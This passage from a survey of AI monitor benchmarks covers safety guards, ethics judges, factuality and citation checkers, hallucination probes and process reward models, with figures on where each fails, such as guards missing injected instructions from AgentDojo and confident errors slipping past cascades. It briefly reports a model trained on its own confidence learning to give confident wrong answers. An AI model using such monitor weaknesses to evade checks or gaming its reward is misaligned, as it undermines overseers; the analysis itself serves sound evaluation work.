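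A guard can score well on such a test without using the policy. Violent text usually breaks some rule, so a guard that flags all violent text will often be right. But it would wrongly flag text for a crime-fiction service that has deliberately left out the rule against violence. *LPG* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of guard by taking 30% of the unsafe examples in DynaBench, deleting every rule that each example broke, and changing the correct answer to "safe". A guard that follows the policy should then change its verdict, while one that reacts to the content will keep flagging the examples.

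*LPG* reports that DynaGuard-4B reaches 71.8% accuracy on the unaltered DynaBench and takes 258 milliseconds per item. It warns that the accuracy may be inflated because the model was trained on data from the same source as the benchmark.

### Chat, agent traces and custom policies

Most of these guards were trained on chat. AI agents produce longer records, called traces, of their plans, the software they called and what it returned. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on a benchmark of agent traces (ATBench) and on two benchmarks that supply a policy with each item (PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench). The table gives F1 scores, with "unsafe" as the class to detect.

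| Guard | Made for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Chat | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Chat | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | Chat | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | Agent traces | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | Custom policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard (4B) | Custom policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General use | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
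| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | All of these | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard has an F1 between 75 and 85 on ordinary prompts but only 9.8 on agent traces. An F1 below 10 means recall or precision was below 10%, so the chat guards are close to useless on agent traces. PolicyGuard has the best score in the table on its own benchmark and the worst on ATBench.

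The scores around 60 are also less impressive than they look, because a program that flags everything has an F1 of 67 if half the items on a benchmark are unsafe. Llama Guard's 59.5 on PolicyGuardBench, far above its other two scores, might just be the result of flagging many items.

To train their own model, UniGuard, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each as a conversation, a single-agent trace and a trace of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard to represent all versions of a case similarly. Without the training for similar representations, the average F1 on the three benchmarks was 20.5 points lower. On chat, UniGuard's scores stayed within about a point of the original Qwen3Guard's.

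The original guard seems to have mainly lacked training on other formats, since a model of the same size could learn them from 1,000 cases. This is encouraging for operators, but the training traces are synthetic, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that the guard would handle new tools or kinds of harm.

The researchers also measured calibration, which is how well a guard's confidence matches its accuracy. If a guard is 95% confident in a group of verdicts and only 60% of them are right, the gap is 35 points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over groups of verdicts with similar confidence. Every public guard they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one of the three benchmarks, while UniGuard's errors were between 6 and 10 points.

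A cascade that sends only uncertain cases to a more expensive monitor or a person works poorly if the first guard is badly calibrated. Errors made with high confidence are never escalated, while correct judgments made with low confidence are escalated unnecessarily. Calibration training raised the share of cases UniGuard could settle itself from 34–42% to 73–78%.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, found a smaller drop when Llama Guard 3 was applied to agent tasks. On a curated set of 60 tool calls, the guard flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable calls. Ray then tested it on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, which plant instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. The guard flagged 54% of the injected instructions, with a false-positive rate of 10%.

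The guard caught 19 of the 35 injected instructions in this test, a sample so small that its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. The guard also saw each instruction without the surrounding task. A request to send money or forward a file may be harmful solely because the user never asked for it, and a guard cannot tell that from the text or a list of harm categories. Ray concludes that a taxonomy of harmful content carries over only partly to the policies that agents need.

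### Predicting when a guard is wrong

Some AI services promise customers that no person will read their traffic, so the company can't label it to find out how often its guard model is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether a second model could estimate that error rate by reading the input and the guard's verdict and predicting whether the verdict is right.

They used 13 public datasets and held out one at a time, so the second model received no examples from the dataset they tested it on. This imitates distribution shift, the difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. The figures below are averages over the 13 datasets. The last column gives results for the most accurate predictor, which in each case was GPT-5.4 prompted with ten labelled examples.

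| Guard | Guard's accuracy | False-positive rate | Missed | Accuracy of the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 10% | 59% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 7% | 46% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 69% | 6% | 49% | 83% |

The guards missed about half of what they should have flagged. But only two of the 13 datasets consist of plain harmful requests. Most of the others contain jailbreaks, injected instructions or attempts to extract secrets, which many harm policies barely cover. The results therefore reflect how well guards defend against attackers more than how well they recognise harm.

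The large improvement over trusting every verdict, shown in the right-hand column, may come from using a stronger judge rather than from learning the guard's weaknesses. With only two labels, predicting that "safe" is wrong is the same as answering "unsafe", so GPT-5.4 was in effect classifying the inputs itself, with the guard's verdict as a hint. Smaller models helped less. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B improved on Granite Guardian by 6 points but did slightly worse than trusting either of the other guards.

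A prediction can still help decide which verdicts to act on. To keep the error rate among accepted verdicts at 15%, Faulkner and colleagues could accept only 38% to 52% of all verdicts, depending on the guard. The rest would need another check, which would be a lot of work for a service that handles millions of exchanges.

Familiar test data can hide this weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards, and all of them were less accurate on prompts from outside public benchmarks.

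### Performance across languages

A guard can be excellent in English and almost useless in another language. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for harmful prompts on RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark:

| Guard | English | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 95.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
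| PolyGuard (7B) | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 74.8 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

NemoGuard has the best English score and one of the worst in Arabic, so an English benchmark would be a poor way to choose a guard for an international service. PolyGuard and the strict Qwen3Guard show that multilingual training data can largely close this gap between languages. Llama Guard 3 is consistent across languages but mediocre in all of them, perhaps because its policy differs from the benchmark's.

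In loose mode, Qwen3Guard's score drops 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic, which means that the model labels many more harmful prompts "controversial" rather than "unsafe" in Arabic than in English. A setting tuned on English traffic can therefore be much more lenient for Arabic speakers.

The differences are smaller for answers. On a benchmark of answers in 17 languages, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores between 76 and 79 in every language that the report lists separately.

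The language of a policy also affects the guards that read it. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes work at Mozilla.ai on AI advice for refugees. Native speakers rated answers to 120 pairs of scenarios in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto, and the team turned the common failures into policies in English and Farsi. The guards scored answers differently under the English and Farsi policies, even though the content was identical.

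The guards also approved claims they could not check, such as that a charity exists. The team therefore gave the judge web search, and 35 people at a conference compared it with a version without search. The two versions gave the same verdict in 90% of cases. Search raised some scores by confirming claims and lowered others by exposing errors. The participants chose their own scenarios and there were no correct labels, so the demonstration does not show which version was more accurate. It does suggest that applying a policy on harmful advice can depend on facts, in which case an ethics monitor needs some of the same tools as a factuality monitor.

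### Tests of moral judgement

Early work on moral judgement focused on verdicts. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios with moral labels that most people would accept. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a model trained to judge everyday conduct. *MoReBench* (2025) argues that such work looks at what a model decides and ignores how it reaches that decision. Two people can defend opposite answers to a real dilemma, and a model can reach a sensible answer for bad reasons.

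*MoReBench* scores models' reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas. Some are from daily life, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked, and others are for AI agents, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. A group of 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, 23,018 in all. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that badly damages the reasoning, to +3, for something essential. A language model checks the chain of thought against each criterion, or a summary of it for models whose chain of thought is hidden.

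The 14 models, all from 2025, met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice. They met only 48% of those about logic, such as explaining how one consideration bears on another, and 53% of those about identifying what matters in the situation. For example, one model weighed the use of AI for mental health support without considering the patients. A harm-policy classifier would pass most of this reasoning because its faults are mainly omissions.

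*MoReBench* scores had little correlation with results on mathematics, coding or general reasoning (between −0.25 and 0.22). Response length may partly explain this, because in several model families the smaller models scored higher, apparently by writing more and so meeting more criteria. When *MoReBench* corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

The most relevant result for monitoring comes from a preliminary check of the judges. The developers compared twelve language models with human experts, who had graded 7,176 pairs of an answer and a criterion. GPT-5 did best, with an F1 of 77.5, and cost $156 to run. The open model gpt-oss-120b reached 76.3 for $1.91, so the developers used it. (These are each judge's lowest scores across five subsets, so the overall scores would be somewhat higher.) A judge with such scores still makes many mistakes,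 even with a philosopher's criteria for a good answer to each dilemma, whereas a monitor in a real service would have to work out the criteria itself.

Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning* (2025), tested models' moral criticism of their own answers. Six models each drafted an answer, then took on the role of a critic and revised it, all in one response. The critic worked from ethical theories, legal principles, the psychology of bias, or no theory.

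The ethical critic raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points across all six models. On BBQ, a test of social bias, its effect ranged from −0.8 to +2.8 points. The psychological critic had the most uneven results. With Google's Gemma 27B, it raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 6.1 points but lowered BBQ accuracy by the same amount. It changed the correctness of 185 BBQ answers, turning 126 from right to wrong, nearly always by replacing the correct answer with "cannot be determined".

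In one BBQ question, one neighbour has low vision and is unemployed, and another wears glasses and is an engineer at a technology company. When asked which one works as a developer, the model correctly chose the engineer, but it abandoned that answer after the critic raised concerns about stereotyping. A monitor that looks for bias could make the same mistake whenever the evidence does favour one person.

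On 480 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, the ethical critic cut DeepSeek-V3's rate of harmful answers from 73% in the draft to 9% in the final answer. The ethical prompt had somehow made the drafts much worse, so the more useful comparison is with plain reflection, which ended at 26%. Among answers in the required format, the final rate across the six models was 9 to 32 percentage points lower with the ethical critic than with plain reflection. All 480 prompts were harmful, so a critic that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

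### What a score means when raters disagree

Disagreement among raters puts a ceiling on how high a monitor can be expected to score. Let $q_i$ be the share of raters who would call item $i$ unsafe. If each of $N$ labels comes from one rater picked at random, the best accuracy that any monitor can expect is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(q_i,\ 1-q_i)$$

Suppose raters all agree on 800 of 1,000 items and are evenly split on the other 200. Even an ideal monitor would match only half of the disputed labels on average, so its expected accuracy is 90%. A monitor that scores 96% has probably learned the habits of those particular raters, for instance by training on other labels from the same people.

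Taking a majority vote raises the highest possible score to 100% but doesn't settle the disputed items. The guard gets a point for matching the majority of one panel, and another panel might have voted the other way. In the example, two guards that are equally good on the 800 clear items could differ by up to 20 points on the whole test, depending only on how closely their answers match that panel's votes on the other 200. Differences of two or three points between guards, which are common in published tables, may therefore have little to do with skill.

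Detailed criteria reduce disagreement among graders, partly because any dispute about what matters morally takes place earlier, when the criteria are written and reviewed. The *MoReBench* experts had an agreement of 0.75 (where 0 is chance), which is high for ethics, but they were judging whether a text met a criterion, not whether the criterion was right. One expert had already written each set of criteria and another had reviewed it.

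The developers checked whether the criteria favour one conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for opposite choices, and the two sets of arguments had nearly identical average scores of 0.53 and 0.55. This result is reassuring, but someone from a tradition that the experts did not represent might have chosen different criteria.

### Whose values the monitor enforces

Critics often object that ethics monitors impose one group's values on everyone who uses the base model. The objection has some merit. About 83% of the *MoReBench* experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Models asked to reason within a given moral theory did better with Kant's ethics of duty (66%) and Bentham's utilitarianism (65%) than with Aristotle's ethics of character (58%).

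Qwen3Guard has a category for false information about governments, historical events and public figures. The largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode on the Qwen team's own set of politically sensitive prompts in Chinese, while the seven other guards score between 5.7 and 48.3. The other guards probably score lower because they follow different policies, not because they interpret the prompts less accurately. Whether a high score is desirable depends on who decides what counts as false.

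Defenders of harm-policy classifiers can reply that people can at least inspect and change a written policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) invites operators to supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also start from written rules. A critic can point to the sentence they object to and propose another. This is not possible with a model like Delphi, whose standard exists only in its training data and weights. Having no ethics monitor would not avoid the problem either, because the base model's training already includes somebody's judgements about what it should refuse.

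The reply is good, but it covers only the written part of the standard. The Qwen team changed what its guard flags without changing the policy, and the guards in Pakzad's work gave different scores when the same policy was in Farsi. The guard's explanation may not reveal such influences, since OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists hallucinated chains of thought among the problems it covers. The power to edit the policy also belongs to the operator, and users may never see it. An operator can at least check whether the guard follows the text by deleting a rule and seeing whether the verdicts change, as *LPG* did.

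## Benchmark tests of factuality monitors

The term "factuality" covers three questions: whether a supplied document supports an answer, whether the answer is true, and whether the base model was unsure of it. A monitor that does well on one can fail on another.

Suppose the base model answers from an outdated leaflet that allows 90 mg of paracetamol per kilogram a day, while the current limit is 60 mg. (These figures are again for illustration.) An ideal monitor for each question would give these verdicts:

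| Answer | Supported by the leaflet? | True? | Was the base model sure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the leaflet's 90 mg/kg | Passes | Flags | Passes |
| Gives the current 60 mg/kg from memory | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| Guesses the year the maker was founded, and happens to be right | Flags | Passes | Flags |
| Confidently repeats a common myth about fever | Flags | Flags | Passes |

A grounding check doesn't flag a faithful summary of a false source. An uncertainty check probably doesn't either, because the model repeats the source's error every time. Uncertainty methods also miss myths that the base model learned in training and repeats consistently, and other models trained on similar text may repeat the same myths.

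### Checking an answer claim by claim

To find out whether a long answer is true, a monitor typically works in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims that can be true or false on their own. "It comes as a syrup, and children can have 90 mg/kg a day" becomes two claims, each with "it" or the missing subject replaced by "paracetamol".
2. It retrieves evidence for each claim from a document, an encyclopedia or the web.
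3. It asks a model whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. It combines the verdicts.

*DeepFact* (2026) compares older checkers using a strict rule for the last step, which combines the verdicts on a sentence's claims. The rule labels the sentence contradicted if any claim is contradicted, and inconclusive if none is contradicted but at least one is unresolved.

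FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) popularized this approach. It split biographies into "atomic facts", each containing a single piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to other topics and checked facts using web searches. It also added steps to rewrite vague references and drop irrelevant claims. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE agreed with crowdsourced annotators on 72% of facts and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. Even if SAFE was right whenever it agreed with the annotators, it would have been wrong on about 7% of the facts (28% × 24%).

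Researchers have since replaced parts of both systems. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) explains that FActScore's extraction method works only for biographies, and cites Song and colleagues' argument that SAFE's relevance step discards many claims worth checking. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only claims that a search could verify. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) preferred VeriScore to both earlier systems because it extracts more sensible claims and searches Google instead of Wikipedia.

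Other successors try to reduce the number of searches, since one sentence can contain many claims and each may need several queries. FIRE searches only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and labels the ones it is confident about without searching. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used a confidence threshold of 0.995 for skipping the search. Like other cascades, these methods miss confident mistakes, because those never reach the second stage.

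Splitting an answer into claims can cause errors. *CREDENCE* (2026), which presents a rival method, finds that FActScore-style splitting often produces claims that are too small and drops qualifiers. For example, "the company says the drug may reduce fever" could become "the drug reduces fever", which needs much stronger evidence. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) cites work showing that verdicts also change with the source the checker receives. The paper compares claim-by-claim checking with judging the whole answer at once.

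### Small grounding checkers and a frontier model

When the operator already has the source document, the monitor can skip the search and only needs to test whether the document supports each claim. Small models can learn this task. MiniCheck, from 2024, matched GPT-4 after training on synthetic examples. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its developers dropped the roughly 21% of candidate training examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label. That removed some bad labels but probably also many of the hard cases.

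The standard test is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 test claims from eleven human-labelled datasets. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of supported claims that the checker passes. Guessing scores 50. In November 2026 the five best published systems were all "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. The top one, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and scored 79.5, while a version with 9 billion scored 77.8.

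Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested two commercial decision models and a general-purpose frontier model on the same 2,992 of these claims. They also tested their own product, GauntletScore, which combines all three. They describe the decision models as fast and cheap but do not name any of the three models or give their sizes.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
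|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | 66.6% | 11.0% | 77.8 |
| Frontier model | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6 |
| GauntletScore (all three) | 77.5% | 17.5% | 80.0 |

The frontier model leads decision model A by only one point, and the combined system's lead over the frontier model is not statistically significant. But the two kinds of model make different mistakes. If 10% of claims were unsupported, about 42% of decision model A's flags would be right, compared with 30% of the frontier model's, but the frontier model would catch more of the unsupported claims. Part of this difference may come from the choice of threshold, since Hobbs and Hinson counted any probability of 0.5 or more as "supported" for every model.

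Decision model A is also weaker on long documents than its average score suggests. On news articles paired with summaries of several sentences, it caught only 21 of 57 unsupported summaries, while GauntletScore caught 33. Many of the extra catches came from reading the summary one sentence at a time, which exposed a single wrong detail such as a time or quantity. The frontier model also did well on a sample of these articles, with a balanced accuracy of 75, compared with 67 for decision model A on the full set. A small checker's average score may therefore overstate how well it would check summaries of long medical documents.

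Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore. They tested each model with only one prompt, so a better prompt might change the ranking. They also describe a second comparison, *RAIM* (Onofri and Di Pietro, 2026), in which ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters voted as a panel. The panel scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge on eight benchmarks, at roughly 1/64 of the price. On this evidence, small checkers come close enough to a frontier model that the choice between them should often depend on cost, at least for short documents.

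### How false alarms add up over many claims

A false-positive rate that looks low for one claim can be high for a whole answer. If a monitor wrongly flags a sound claim with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a sound answer with $n$ claims is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a monitor wrongly flags 3% of correct claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one claim in a correct 20-claim answer is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A rule that blocks any answer containing a flagged claim would therefore block almost half of all correct answers of this length. To keep that figure at 5%, the false-positive rate per claim would have to be about 0.26%.

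The monitor's errors won't be fully independent, since claims in the same answer share a topic and often a source. If the errors cluster, fewer correct answers get a false flag, but those that do get several. In the extreme case where the monitor flags either all 20 claims or none, a correct answer has only a 3% chance of being flagged. The average number of false flags per answer is 0.6 whether or not the errors cluster.

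Measured false-flag rates are much higher than 3%. At decision model A's rate of 10.5%, a sound answer with 20 claims would have an 89% chance of at least one false flag. On the long news articles, both decision models had rates below 3%, but they caught only about a third of the unsupported summaries.

An operator could require two monitors to agree before flagging a claim. If each has a 3% false-positive rate and 80% recall, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among 20 sound claims falls to about 2%, but recall falls to 64%. GauntletScore has a similar rule for contradictions, but it still rejects 17.5% of supported claims because it also requires strong support before confirming a claim. Highlighting a doubtful claim is often better than blocking the whole answer, because the reader can check a false flag in a moment.

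### Semantic entropy

Some methods need no outside source because they measure whether the base model is unsure. The best known is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024. The monitor asks the base model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a small language model can judge. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

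$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example in which a model, asked for the capital of Canada, answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The two Toronto answers form one group, so the three groups have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. The entropy would be zero if all four answers were "Ottawa", which is correct, or if all four were "Toronto", which is wrong.

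Farquhar and colleagues were aware of this limit. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they showed the method detects confabulations, a subset of false answers in which the model is in effect guessing. The method is also slow because it needs several extra answers to each question. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses 25 samples per prompt in its test.

Later tests have mostly been disappointing. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the model. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, scored 0.67 to 0.76 and needs only the original answer. *BEACON* (2026), which presents a competing detector, reports 0.60 for semantic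 entropy on its own benchmark.

These results may somewhat understate how well semantic entropy performs. Li and colleagues drew only five samples per question, and their question-answering average includes multiple-choice tests, where a model has few ways to vary its answer. Semantic entropy did much better on short trivia questions in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), with an AUROC of 0.91 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.81 for Llama-3.3-70B.

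### Probes for invented names and facts

Obeso and colleagues built a monitor to flag invented names, dates and citations while the base model was still writing. They used prompts that invite detailed answers, such as questions about court cases, and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or similar item ("entity") in the answers. They then labeled every token in an unsupported entity "hallucinated" and trained probes to predict these labels from activations at a layer near the end of the base model.

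Sometimes only one token in a multi-token entity is wrong, such as the last digits of "born in 2002". Training therefore rewarded the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in a hallucinated entity and low scores to every token in a correct one. A stronger version of the probe also adds small adjustable components, called LoRA adapters, to the base model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

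| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (not used in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Mathematics (not used in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The mathematics result is surprising because the probes had learned only to find invented entities. They may be detecting a more general signal that the model is uncertain. Probes also worked on text written by other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC. An operator without access to the base model's activations could therefore run that model's answers through a second, open model, though this takes extra compute. Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones, so cheap trivia data cannot replace labelled long answers.

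Despite the high AUROCs, the best probes caught only about 70% of hallucinated entities in long answers at a 10% false-positive rate. If errors were independent, an answer containing 20 correct names and dates would have an 88% chance of at least one false flag. Obeso and colleagues also had Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer whenever a probe score was too high. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they concluded that the probes were not reliable enough for production.

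The labels limit what these figures can show. When the team planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The probes also target invented entities rather than false relations between real ones, such as a real discovery attributed to the wrong real scientist. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), language models used as detectors were best at spotting wrong entities, worse at wrong relations and worst at errors spanning a whole sentence.

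### Replications of the probe results

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the approach with Qwen2.5-7B and also found that probes beat simple uncertainty measures. It used the same kind of labelled data, so it doesn't test whether the labels are right. Li and colleagues tested an older probe, SAPLMA, on their question-answering datasets. Its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.81, higher than that of semantic entropy or perplexity for all four models. Their labels came from GPT-4o-mini rather than from people.

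*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, among the highest published scores. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that HaluEval puts both the correct and the invented answer in the prompt. A simple comparison of the wording, with no access to the model, reached 0.98. A near-perfect score on this dataset is therefore little evidence that a probe detects anything inside the model.

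Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tested 22 methods on models' free-form answers. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, SAPLMA and their own probe scored about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B, while methods that learn without labels scored near chance. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

But Li and colleagues' SAPLMA probes scored 0.70 to 0.78 on RAGTruth prompts. The difference may come from how the two teams ran the test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 answers with expert labels and kept a fifth of them for testing, so they had few examples for either training or testing. Li and colleagues had each model write new answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also reports success on RAGTruth with probes that read a second model's activations, but cautions that the training and test labels follow the same convention. Supervised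 probes seem to detect something real, but an operator would need to train and test them on labelled answers from their own service.

### HALLMARK and citation checkers

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows that checkers still raise many false alarms on citations. Citations should be among the easiest claims to check, because public databases list most published papers. The benchmark has 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 are real and 1,490 are false in one of 14 ways. Some false entries have an obvious fault, such as a publication year in the future. Harder ones list a real paper with the wrong authors, change a word or two of a title, or cite a plausible paper that doesn't exist.

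The table shows results on the main public set of 1,119 entries. The precision column assumes that 2% of citations are false, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. Costs are estimates from list prices.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Cost per 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% | $3.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% | $5.00 |
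| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% | $1.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% | $5.61 |
| bibtex-updater (rule-based) | 82% | 5% | 25% | Near zero |

Kim and colleagues estimate that LLM checking costs about 100 times as much as rule-based tools. Agentic versions, in which the model decides which lookups to make, cost 2 to 5 times as much as other LLM checkers without proportional gains. In runs from May 2026, giving Sonnet 4.6 a lookup tool raised its recall from 78% to 99%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 13% to 43%. If 2% of citations were false, its precision would drop from about 11% to 4%.

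The model fees are small compared with the cost of human review. In a batch of 1,000 citations with 20 false ones, GPT-5.1 would wrongly flag about 400 real papers. The model's check cost $1.55, but a person who spent one minute on each of those papers would need almost seven hours.

The agentic checkers raise so many false alarms because they tend to flag a citation when one database has no record of it, and no database covers everything. Kim and colleagues isolated this effect with a simple program that searched three databases. When the program flagged every citation missing from at least one database, its false-positive rate was 73%. Flagging only citations missing from all three cut the rate to 5%, but recall fell from 84% to 25%, because a citation that lists the wrong authors for a real paper still turns up in a title search.

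A cascade of the rule-based bibtex-updater and Sonnet 4.6 did much better. Bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 entries and sent the other 237 to Sonnet, which could make further lookups. The cascade reached 99% recall with a 4% false-positive rate, counting any entry that neither could settle as flagged. But Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results and the cascade's as an upper bound.

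The figures for LLMs can change quickly. Between May and September 2026, Opus 4.7's false-positive rate on the same entries rose from 7% to 15%, although the prompt and the model's name stayed the same. Recent papers are a bigger problem for many models. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as fake. The two Claude models wrongly flagged 7% and 12%.

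Most of HALLMARK's false entries are real citations that the researchers altered, so they also tested checkers on 341 journal citations that ChatGPT had written. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater as a tool caught 98% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the real ones, versus 47% of those in the main set. The databases covered the real articles well, which left fewer ambiguous results for the model to misread. Altered author lists remained hard to detect, and no reliable checker working alone caught more than a quarter of them.

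Even with a 5% false-positive rate, a paper with 40 correct references has an 87% chance of at least one false flag if errors are independent. HALLMARK tests only whether the bibliographic details are right, so it doesn't cover answers that cite a real paper correctly but misstate its findings. Only a monitor that reads the paper could catch those errors.

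## Benchmark tests of reasoning monitors

A reasoning monitor can check each step of the working, check only the final answer, or search the chain of thought for unwanted behaviour. In the paracetamol example, a step checker should flag "15 × 20 = 400" and an answer checker should flag the dose of 400 mg. A monitor for unwanted behaviour should flag a chain of thought in which the base model takes a dose the parent suggested and works backwards to a calculation that supports it.

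Researchers built most step checkers and answer checkers to train models, not to monitor them in use. Unlike developers during training, chatbot operators usually don't have the correct answers. A good benchmark score can therefore be weak evidence that a checker would work well on live traffic.

### How a process reward model scores steps

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to score each step of a solution, usually by estimating the probability that the step is correct. Developers use the scores to train other models or to pick the best of several solutions. An operator could also use them to flag faulty reasoning.

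Training a process reward model (PRM) requires solutions with a label on every step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used labels written by people. On maths problems, their PRM did better than a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right.

Human labels are expensive, so a later method called Math-Shepherd generates them automatically. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains, a second model continues the solution $N$ times from a given step, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer:

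$$\text{label}_t = \frac{\text{continuations from step } t \text{ that reach the reference answer}}{N}$$

If the second model writes eight continuations from "15 × 20 = 300" and all of them end with 300 mg, the label is 1. If only one of eight continuations from "15 × 20 = 400" corrects the mistake, the label is 0.125. These labels measure the chance of success from a given step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is valid. A wrong step would get a high label if the model is good at correcting itself, and a valid step in a very hard problem could get a low one.

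Math-Shepherd also needs a reference answer for every problem. *ScalePRM* (2025) avoids this by having a verifier model judge each step without one. Training without reference answers can fail badly if the model is rewarded for its own confidence instead. When *ScalePRM* tested INTUITOR, a method that does this, the reward rose steadily, but accuracy on three maths tests collapsed after 150 training steps as the model learned to give confident wrong answers.

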